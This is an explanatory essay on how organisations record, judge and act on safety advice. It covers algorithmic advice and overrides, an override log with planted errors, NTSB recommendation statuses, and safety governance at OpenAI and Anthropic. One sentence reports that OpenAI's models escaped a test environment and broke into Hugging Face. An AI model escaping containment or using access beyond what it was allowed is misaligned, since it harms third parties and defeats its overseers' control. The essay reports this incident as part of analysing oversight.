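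Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011 it added the measure the program was trying to maximise, which compares clearance revenue with the full-price value of the starting stock, but adherence did not change detectably. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week and product group a year earlier. Adherence in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 points relative to other countries. Among franchise managers, it rose by 15.3 points for those who had followed the program least and fell by 4.7 for those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern could be due to extreme scores tending to move back towards the average.

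Zara changed every screen at once, so the researchers had to use the managers of its own stores as the comparison. The comparison is rough because those managers had helped to design the changes and, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, were already using the revenue measure before it appeared. Still, the second change worked better than the first, which suggests that the new screens did more than remind managers that the program existed.

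Everyone at the pressing plant can see how many parts a press has made today, but not how many injuries have been avoided. A notice that the crew tested 17 switches this month would probably do little. Reporting 17 out of 20, against 12 in the same month last year, would give the crew something to judge the number by.

### The few who override well

In the United States, some bail judges receive an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges' mistakes are hard to count because, although courts find out when a released defendant absconds, nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Similarly, a manager who stops a press never learns whether it would have hurt anyone.

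Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to estimate judges' accuracy despite this gap. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but they seem to have made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, as a good plant manager does on noticing that the clutch on press 2 has begun to slip. They also seem to have overreacted less to very striking events, such as an amputation at another factory, which may lead a manager to stop the wrong press.

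Overrides can also depend on things that should not matter. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted whether sentencing judges departed from an algorithm's advice. If the plant granted more exceptions on the night shift or for agency workers, the analyst would want to know why.

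These results support keeping a record of each person's overrides, because a single rule for everyone either stops people with good judgement from overriding or lets people with poor judgement continue. However, one supervisor may make only a dozen overrides a year, too few to tell skill from luck.

### When people stop checking

An adviser may not notice too much deference, because people who accept everything give her less trouble than people who argue. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains with a simple model how better advice can make decisions worse. Suppose that a right decision is worth 1, and that checking the advice takes effort worth 0.1 and always reveals the truth. If the advice is wrong 15 per cent of the time, checking is worthwhile, and people catch every mistake. If the advice improves and is wrong only 8 per cent of the time, checking is no longer worthwhile,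 and people accept wrong advice 8 times in 100.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge from CVs whether candidates were good enough at maths to interview. The candidates were real people who had taken a maths test for an international survey, so he knew the right answers. He gave each recruiter one of three tools or none, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. After 12 practice cases, each recruiter judged 32 CVs without feedback. The table gives approximate results, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

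| Tool | Tool's accuracy alone | How often recruiters followed it | Seconds per CV | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 72% |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 50 per cent longer on each CV than those with the better one. They were no more accurate in the share of decisions they got right, where the gap between 75 and 74 per cent could easily be chance. They scored slightly higher on a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, but that difference is of borderline statistical significance.

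Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may get better results from less accurate tools. Safety advisers should be slow to accept that. Recruiters with the better tool would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had followed it blindly, but they were right only 74 per cent of the time. They departed from it on about 26 CVs in 100, and the averages imply that roughly 8 of those departures corrected one of the tool's 15 mistakes and 18 rejected sound advice. Recruiters with the weaker tool were more attentive, and the same rough sums suggest that they caught nearly all of its 25 mistakes but also rejected about 23 correct recommendations.

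People can also defer for reasons unconnected with the quality of the advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little. The judges probably feared overruling a warning, a motive that McLaughlin and Spiess describe.

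People do not always defer to algorithmic advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American college. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. Their decisions hardly changed when the same applicant got the more favourable score. The experiment cannot show whether they weighed the score sensibly or ignored it. An organisation can use this method to check for too much deference without waiting for outcomes, because the method needs only two sources of advice of similar quality.

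Having a person sign off advice can make other people defer to it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied 27 bankers at a German savings bank who advised customers on investing in loans. Each banker made a recommendation, saw an algorithm's rating of the risk, and then had the final say. The bankers' final recommendations matched the algorithm's 70 per cent of the time, so they did not simply accept its advice. They were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the algorithm alone. That difference could be due to chance, but the study included too few bankers to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

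The researchers then showed the advice to the bank's customers. On the four loans where the bankers and the algorithm gave identical advice, customers followed it 79 per cent of the time if told that a banker had worked on it with an AI, and 68 per cent if told that it came from an AI alone. The banker's involvement had not made the bank's advice detectably more accurate. A follow-up experiment suggested that customers simply felt more comfortable with a person involved. The finance director at the pressing plant might also feel more comfortable with a list that "the plant manager has reviewed", even if the manager read only the first page.

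### The override log

The analyst can ask the plant to keep an override log, which records each departure from the advice with a one-line reason. Crews would learn to depart from the advice without recording it if the form were long or if the plant punished honest entries. The reason should contain a fact that somebody could check. For example, the analyst can investigate "part 114 catches on the left edge" but not "not practical". An operator who wants to stop a press should be able to stop it first and explain afterwards.

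Suppose that the plant later adds a monitoring unit, which measures how quickly each press stops and recommends before every shift whether to run it. A few lines of the log might look like this:

| Date | Advice | What the crew did | Reason | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Keep the guard on press 3 for every job | Moved part 114 to press 1, with tongs | It catches on the guard | It does, and the maker can supply a wider guard |
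| 31 March | Keep the guard on press 3 for every job | Ran 40 brackets with the guard off | Rush order | Nothing wrong with the guard |
| 9 September | Stop press 2 | Ran it | Loose sensor | True, but nobody had reported it |
| 15 September | Run press 4 | Ran it | None needed | Worn brake, which the unit does not measure |

The first entry is the response to the operator's request. Press 1 has no guard yet and already uses tongs, so the crew can make the long part there and the trial can go on. The last entry, the most dangerous decision of the four, is an acceptance. A log of overrides alone would have left it out, so reviewers should also examine a random sample of the cases where the crew followed the advice. It helps if they inspect the press and form their own view before they learn what the crew decided.

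The acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of whether a supervisor defers too much. Suppose that at each of three plants the unit makes 1,000 recommendations a year and the supervisor accepts 980 of them. At the first, the unit is wrong 20 times and the supervisor catches every mistake. At the second, the unit is also wrong 20 times, but the supervisor never checks it and overrides 20 recommendations because of rush orders. At the third, the supervisor does the same and the unit is wrong 100 times.

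| | Good advice, careful supervisor | Good advice, no checking | Poor advice, no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong advice accepted in a year | 0 | about 20 | about 98 |
| Wrong advice expected in a sample of 50 acceptances | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The reasons in the log would be the first clue, since one supervisor writes about brakes and the other two write about customers. A sample of 50 acceptances would almost certainly expose the problem at the third plant, because the chance that it contains no wrong advice is about 1 in 200. It would often miss the problem at the second, where that chance is more than 1 in 3. The supervisor there will escape the consequences of deferring too much until the unit develops a fault.

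The reviewer can tell the first two plants apart by giving the supervisor a few recommendations that she knows are wrong and counting how many he catches, much as Dell'Acqua could score his recruiters because he knew the answers. Ten planted errors are enough to be useful. A supervisor who catches half of all errors would miss all ten only about once in a thousand times, and one who catches all ten probably catches at least three-quarters of all errors.

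Planting errors on live machinery would be reckless, so the maintenance crew should lock the press first. Then nothing will move if the unit wrongly displays "run" and the supervisor agrees. The supervisor must be able to find the fault by looking, and it must be about as hard to find as a real one, or his score will make him seem better at catching faults than he is. Staff should know that planted errors exist, but not when to expect them. The plant should also use few of them. Ten in 1,000 pieces of advice would hardly lower the quality of the advice, but 100 would give supervisors a good reason to stop trusting it.

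If a supervisor misses most of them, the plant can ask him to write down his own judgement before he sees the unit's, as the German bankers did. That takes time, so he might do it on one shift in ten.

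## Recording responses and judging whether a recommendation was adopted

When the analyst returns to the pressing plant in December, the manager tells her that he has dealt with all three of her recommendations. He has put a guard on press 3 and bought the tongs, and the finance director has agreed to pay for the other four guards. She has to decide how much of this counts as adoption and record her decision so that someone else can check it.

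Since 1967, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has recorded responses to more than 15,800 safety recommendations and judged whether each was adopted, though it has no power to enforce them.

### From issue to closure

The NTSB can issue a recommendation at any stage of an investigation. It sends each one to the recipient it thinks is best able to act, such as a federal agency, a state, a manufacturer or a trade union. NTSB staff work with the investigators to make each recommendation measurable, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

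A new recommendation automatically gets the status "open, await response". The NTSB asks the recipient to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and to describe what it has done or will do and by when. Staff assess the reply and draft a letter that gives the recommendation a new status, which the board's members must approve. While the recommendation is open, the recipient should report each milestone and write at least once a year. Only a board vote can close a recommendation, according to an older NTSB page, and closure usually takes several years.

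The statuses in this table come from NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

| File | Status | When the NTSB uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Await response | The recipient has not yet replied |
| Open | Response received | The board has not yet approved an assessment of the reply |
| Open | Acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the board asked |
| Open | Acceptable alternate response | The recipient plans something else that would meet the same objective |
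| Open | Unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees, offers a poor alternative or is too slow, and the board wants it to think again |
| Closed | Acceptable action | The recipient has done what the board asked |
| Closed | Acceptable alternate action | The recipient has met the objective in another way |
| Closed | Exceeds recommended action | The recipient has done more than the board envisaged |
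| Closed | Unacceptable action | The recipient still disagrees and the board has no more evidence to offer, or the recipient has taken too long |
| Closed | No response received | The recipient never replied |
| Closed | Reconsidered | The recipient convinced the board that the advice was wrong, had already complied, or could not act |
| Closed | No longer applicable | Events have removed the need, or the recipient has gone out of business |
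| Closed | Superseded | A newer recommendation replaces this one |

Other advisers could usefully copy the distinction between an acceptable response, which is a promise, and an acceptable action, which is finished work. They could also copy the "reconsidered" status, which lets an adviser withdraw bad advice without recording a refusal. The system's weakness is that a status depends largely on what the recipient has told the board, and recipients can describe a change more favourably in a letter than an inspector would.

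### Why 88 per cent is not the adoption rate

In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations, 14 of them urgent. It closed 67 as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, a success rate of 88 per cent. Most of the recommendations it closed that year were issued in earlier years, so this rate does not show what share of the 2025 recommendations recipients adopted.

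The NTSB also counts a new recommendation once, however many recipients it has, but counts closures by recipient. A recommendation to twelve railways would add one to the number issued and, if all twelve complied, twelve to the number closed. So 67 closures out of 131 new recommendations, or 51 per cent, is not an adoption rate either.

The 88 per cent figure also excludes open recommendations. There were 1,143 of these on 30 September 2025, about fifteen for each of the 76 closed that year. A refusal lowers the rate only once the board gives up and closes the recommendation, so a board that keeps refused recommendations open makes recipients look more cooperative than they are.

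The choice of year also affects the figures. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the NTSB reports that it issued 138 recommendations and closed 79 as acceptable.

### Following one batch of recommendations

It is better to track every recommendation from a given period. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, did this for the 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. By 31 January 2025, when the newest were five years old, recipients had completed 80 to the board's satisfaction. The board had closed 29 as unacceptable, reconsidered 4 and dropped 5 whose recipients no longer existed. The other 69 were still open, 55 with a plan the board accepted and 14 with a response it did not.

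| What counts as adopted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, out of all recommendations | 80 ÷ 187 | 43% |
| Completed or with an accepted plan, out of all recommendations | 135 ÷ 187 | 72% |
| Completed, out of closed files | 80 ÷ 118 | 68% |
| Completed, out of files closed as acceptable or unacceptable | 80 ÷ 109 | 73% |

The 73 per cent is calculated in the same way as the 88 per cent for 2025. The 43 per cent is the most cautious figure, and would rise to 80 per cent if recipients completed all 69 open recommendations. An adviser should therefore publish the rate for the whole batch, with the number of recommendations still open and how long they have been open. Waiting for every file to close would take too long, since a third of the recommendations the board closed had been open for nearly five years or more.

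The NTSB used to publish a single acceptance rate. Its *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* gives a rate of 82.2 per cent for 2008, and between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent for every year from 1988. Rates based on each year's closures alone would probably have varied more, so these are probably cumulative rates since 1967, which one bad year would barely change.

*Up in the Air*, by the journalists Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, gives a less flattering figure for the FAA alone. It covers 1,396 aviation recommendations that the NTSB had sent the agency since 2000. Nearly 25 per cent had been closed as unacceptable or replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. Another 187 were still open (by coincidence, the same number as in Roggow's batch), and the board considered the FAA's response unacceptable in about a third of them. The remaining recommendations, about 62 per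 cent of the total or 71 per cent of those closed, may have ended well.

The 82 per cent and 71 per cent figures can both be right. The older figure covers every kind of transport and recipient. The journalists' figure covers only the FAA and groups replaced recommendations with failed ones, although a replacement may have been better advice. Their figure is the better guide to how the FAA treats advice.

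Cost explains some of the refusals. Featherston and colleagues found references to cost-benefit analysis in the correspondence on at least 29 of the recommendations with an unacceptable status. The FAA has to show that a major new rule is worth its cost, but the NTSB does not formally study what its recommendations would cost or save.

### The Reagan National recommendations

In March 2025, before completing its final report on the January 2025 collision, the NTSB urged the FAA to ban helicopters permanently from the area near the airport while certain runways were in use, GPB reported. The NTSB adopted the final report in January 2026, with 75 findings and 50 recommendations, and sent out the recommendations on 17 February. The FAA's answers appeared on the NTSB's website on 18 May, the last day of the 90-day response period.

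An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current that the agency had fully addressed seven of the recommendations made to it and planned to address more than half by the end of 2027. In many of its written answers, the FAA said only that it was reviewing or evaluating the matter. The Army agreed with seven of the eight recommendations made to it, or at least with their intent.

Six months after the final report, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy was much less satisfied. "We are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps", she wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026). By then, the FAA and the Army had agreed to close a helicopter route near the airport and to stop relying on pilots to keep aircraft apart by sight, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). Homendy was pressing Congress to pass a bill and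 had reason to stress what was missing. But the FAA may have taken useful steps even though many of the gaps remained open.

At the end of August, WVTF's *Aviation expert warns delays in improvements pose risks to airplane safety* (2026) reported that all but one of the recommendations were still open. The station counted 52 recommendations instead of 50, so its tally may be slightly off. If the count is roughly right, the board had accepted hardly any of the seven that the FAA considered finished.

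In September the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. One of them concerned ADS-B In, the cockpit receiver that shows pilots nearby traffic. Homendy told Shepardson that it could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had written in May that it would start making rules about equipment, but in September the board still could not tell whether those rules would require ADS-B In. The agency's letter also described reviews of helicopter routes and a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart, but, as Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* points out, those steps did not answer the request for receivers.

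Bryan Bedford, who runs the FAA, said in July that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. Congress has been slow to give it. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill requiring ADS-B receivers, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The House passed its own bill in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10. Senator Ted Cruz announced the agreement in principle on 17 November, with the rules for military aircraft still unsettled. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* reported that he hoped to pass a bill by the end of the year.

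The Army was planning to resume the helicopter training flights in the area that the FAA had suspended in May 2025. CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights* reported that Homendy said they could restart as early as 1 December. After lawmakers and the NTSB objected, the Army postponed the flights and now hopes to resume them in January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. Twenty-two months after the collision, no law or FAA rule requires ADS-B In.

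### What makes recipients reply

The U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, 90 days to respond to an NTSB recommendation and requires a timetable with any promise to adopt it. A 2024 law requires the NTSB to publish every recommendation and response in a free online database. Each year the Secretary must report to Congress on unfinished recommendations about airlines and explain any missed deadline. The 2024 law abolished a separate yearly report on the progress of regulations.

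The NTSB has to follow up with other recipients itself. It reports that in fiscal year 2025 its staff assessed 121 replies and made 138 calls and emails to recipients who had not answered.

On 28 July 2026, the day after Homendy's statement, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 procedures for handling the NTSB's advice. Each of its agencies must now appoint a liaison officer, meet the NTSB at least quarterly and tell the department's leaders about any impasse. Each must also report in writing, by 1 December every year, the status of every open recommendation and the next step. The law provides for a refusal with reasons, but the order asks agencies to "identify barriers" instead, which may hide refusals because a list of barriers is harder to count as one.

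Publicity also puts pressure on recipients, though there is little evidence that it speeds adoption. From 1990 to 2023 the NTSB kept a Most Wanted List of the improvements it considered most important. Roggow notes that several issues stayed on the list for years and that research on it is scarce. Comparing listed and unlisted issues would not show whether the list worked, because the NTSB chose issues partly according to whether conditions favoured change, so listed issues might have moved faster anyway. The NTSB now publicises recommendations that recipients have completed, which may encourage those recipients but puts no pressure on any that have refused.

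Accidents probably prompt new rules. Roggow cites research by Waycaster and colleagues, who found that commercial aviation gained far more safety regulation between 2002 and 2009 than other kinds of transport, partly because of major fatal accidents. But repeating a recommendation after each new accident does not reliably get it adopted. In 2016 the NTSB made three related recommendations about charter and commuter flights. The board repeated one of them seven times before the FAA required these operators to have a formal safety management system, and the board closed that recommendation in August 2024. It had repeated the other two, on recording and monitoring flight data, five and six times, and in January 2025 both were still open, with responses the board considered unacceptable. Featherston and colleagues counted at least 19 deaths in the later accidents that led the board to repeat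 its request for recorders.

Repeated recommendations are also a biased sample, because the NTSB repeats only those that nobody has yet adopted. A simple comparison would therefore make repetition appear to slow adoption.

Recommendations labelled "urgent" have a better record, but there are very few cases. Roggow's batch contained two. In one, the board asked the FAA to stop passenger flights with open doors if passengers could not quickly release their harnesses, and the FAA did so three days later. The board took 129 days to close the file, so an adviser who measures speed should record both the date the change took effect and the date the file closed. Stopping a type of flight is also simpler than fitting new equipment to thousands of aircraft, so the type of request may matter more than the label.

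### What to keep on file

To judge whether a recommendation was adopted, an adviser needs a record of exactly what action it called for, who was responsible and when it was due. The record also needs to include proof of the change and the result of a later check on whether it lasted.

In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. Part of the mechanism that controlled its pitch had come unscrewed because a lock ring was missing. After an NTSB recommendation, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, changed its maintenance manual to require mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism, instead of judging whether the old one can be reused. The NTSB closed the file in April 2026.

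The new manual is good evidence that the recommendation was adopted, because anyone can read it and it is what the board asked for. It doesn't show that mechanics follow the manual. To find that out, someone would have to inspect a sample of aircraft, or compare the number of rings that workshops bought with the number of repairs they did.

At the pressing plant the analyst can do both kinds of check in a day.

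| Recommendation | Owner and date | What the manager reports | What the analyst finds | Her record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested guard on press 3 | Plant manager, 1 March | Done | The guard is on, and the press will not start when a test is overdue | Closed, acceptable action |
| Tongs at every press without a tested guard | Plant manager, 1 February | Done | The tongs at presses 4 and 5 are still in their wrapping | Open, unacceptable response |
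| Money for the other four guards | Finance director, 15 June | Agreed | No order and no delivery date | Open, unacceptable response |

The plant manager counts all three recommendations as adopted, but the inspector who made them counts one, and finds that one press in five has the full protection she recommended. She should report both the number of recommendations adopted and the share of presses fully protected, because a plant could carry out most of the recommendations and still leave most of its operators at risk.

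Before the inspector closes the file on press 3, she should check more than the day of her visit, because the crew knew she was coming. If the press records whether its guard was shut, she can look at 20 working days picked at random. The crew ran 40 brackets without the guard in March, so to find out whether they have stopped, she should pick days since then. If the guard was shut throughout all 20 days, she can be 95 per cent confident that the crew bypassed it on fewer than about 14 per cent of working days in that period.

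### False signs of success

The finance director's agreement is the most common false sign that a recommendation has been adopted. The FAA told Featherston and colleagues that it "agrees with the vast majority" of the NTSB's recommendations, but an organisation can agree before anyone has to write a rule or buy equipment. A recommendation can also stall after the adviser accepts a plan for it. In Roggow's batch, all 55 open recommendations with an accepted plan were at least five years old.

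A recipient may also act on only part of a recommendation. In 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from a runway that was too short, and 49 people died. The NTSB asked the FAA to require all types of commercial aircraft to carry equipment that warns pilots of such mistakes. The FAA required it for airlines but not for other flights that carry passengers for hire, and the NTSB closed the recommendation without an acceptable result. A yes-or-no record would have shown this as either full adoption or complete refusal.

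An adviser who asks only whether a policy exists may record a measure as adopted when it isn't being carried out. Before the Reagan National collision, FAA rules already required a yearly review of helicopter route charts, but The Air Current reported that the agency could not show it had done the reviews. The helicopter's route passed within 75 vertical feet of the airliner's path, which the NTSB said a review should have caught.

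A temporary measure can look permanent until someone wants to end it, as the Army did with its training flights. The analyst should therefore record when a measure expires and who can lift it. If the plant manager has told the crew to stop using press 5 until its guard arrives, the analyst should note that the manager can reverse this verbally.

Finally, a recipient may carry out the advice in full without anyone finding out whether it worked. In November 2026 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the FAA had not consistently checked whether its corrective actions were effective, according to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*. The analyst can set a date in the file to compare near misses on press 3 with those in the year before the guard was fitted. She should also ask whether the crew still reports near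 misses as readily, because reports could fall even if the press is no safer.

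## Who decides on safety advice inside AI developers

The NTSB advises organisations it does not belong to, but safety advisers at an AI developer usually work for the people who decide whether to follow their advice. Each developer sets out its arrangement in a policy it wrote itself, often called a frontier safety framework ("frontier" models are the most capable ones). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows that such policies commonly include conditions for halting development and some oversight from inside and outside the company. The policies differ in who holds those powers, as those of OpenAI and Anthropic show.

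### One recommendation at OpenAI

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" when it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches either threshold, and also while it develops a Critical one.

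Suppose that OpenAI's staff have built a model that may be able to break into well-defended networks without human help. They run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a closer look, for example by outside experts. If it finds that the model has reached the High threshold, the staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.

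The group can then recommend launching the model, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards. For instance, it might advise limiting access to vetted security firms until staff have retested the monitoring. Under the framework, the group tries to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible. That should help adoption, if executives dislike disruption as much as factory managers do, but it may also lead the group to ask for less than it thinks necessary.

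The recommendation goes to OpenAI's chief executive or a designee, who has the final say and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot block a launch by withholding its opinion.

Leadership also appoints the group's members, for a year at a time, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Members who want another term therefore have a reason to avoid conflict with leadership. But OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so they may find out if executives overrule the group. The public may not find out, because the framework commits OpenAI to publishing its test results and its reasons for a launch but does not mention publishing the group's recommendation.

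### What the board's committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments before a February 2025 summit in Paris that the committee could also delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

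That power gained legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission alongside its duty to shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the change, set conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would permit. The company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. In decisions on these matters, committee members and company directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits.

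OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority. Delaware's attorney general will receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

| Who | How they get the role | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Leadership appoints staff for one-year terms | Judge a model's abilities and safeguards, and recommend what to do | Leadership can reject the advice or act without it |
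| Chief executive or designee | The chief executive runs the company and may name someone else to decide | Decide on launches and accept the remaining risk | The committee can halt a release, and the board can reverse a decision |
| Safety and Security Committee | Members come from the nonprofit's board | Demand information, require safeguards and halt releases | Members are part-time and rely on the company for information |
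| Nonprofit board | Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board | Reverse decisions, and appoint or remove the company's directors | Most members also have duties to the company |

Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. In May 2026, Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that OpenAI had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners at two advocacy groups, quotes the testimony but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee used these powers. OpenAI may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays the company could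 easily accept.

The committee may find it more useful to ask for more data than to refuse a launch. If it says it needs the data to finish its review, it stops the launch for the time being without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

But the committee has to know what to ask. The campaigners found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff to help with oversight. They also could not tell whether the committee had heard about the security failures that led up to a serious breach in July 2026. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the committee had not known about the earlier failures, its authority over safety was mostly formal.

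The campaigners rated OpenAI on 20 commitments from the restructuring. They counted five as met, including the committee's power to halt releases, and presumed another eight met because nothing public suggested otherwise. The right of approval is among those eight because OpenAI has not published the contract. They rated three as potentially breached and the rest as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The campaigners oppose much of what OpenAI has done, but their "presumed" ratings are cautious, and OpenAI could settle several of them by publishing documents.

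The company has since met one of the commitments that were not yet due. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, notes that nine of the 11 directors still have duties to both organisations.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. In the May 2025 version, the company committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised that if a model needed the next level of safeguards and the company couldn't put them in place at once, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

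The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that took effect in February 2026 relies more on explaining decisions in public. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports explaining why it continues to develop and deploy models. The reports assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose. Anthropic can therefore state that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead with its own models.

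Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors to the board, must both approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk. This rule is a check on the tempting argument that a dangerous model does little harm if a competitor is about to release a similar one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows for this argument. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The framework does not require any additional body to agree. OpenAI's conditions would be stronger if someone outside the management had to confirm that they were met, and Anthropic's approvers would have a clearer task if they worked to similar conditions.

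Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the campaigners behind the OpenAI ratings, says that the February version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly choices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial.

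Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a rule forcing it to. Calvin's complaint is about what happens when it doesn't want to. A developer can reasonably argue for dropping a promise to stop alone, because its pause may achieve little if the others carry on. But dropping the promise makes it harder for a safety adviser inside the company to argue for a pause. Besides showing that the company has not met the standard, which would be enough under a firm rule, she also has to argue that the benefits of stopping outweigh the drawbacks.

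Anthropic keeps changing its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. That version has a section on outside review of Risk Reports, covering how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they get. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and to how the company governs and reviews the reports. Judging whether Anthropic followed its policy therefore requires knowing which version applied at the time.

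The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the report's assessment of misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Claude may catch errors in the reasoning, but it is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer because the assessment is partly about whether to trust models like it.

### What the law makes binding

In April 2025, American developers could break their safety commitments without real consequence, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. That has since partly changed. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers whose models pose systemic risks, and its Code of Practice explains how they can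 meet those duties.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to satisfy both. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents differ a good deal.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
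| Manipulating people, for example in elections | Left to other policies | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| A model with Critical abilities | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No rule to halt development |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them if it thinks a launch warrants it and good ones are available | OpenAI may consult them |
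| If OpenAI breaks it | OpenAI investigates and corrects the breach itself | OpenAI risks penalties under California's law |

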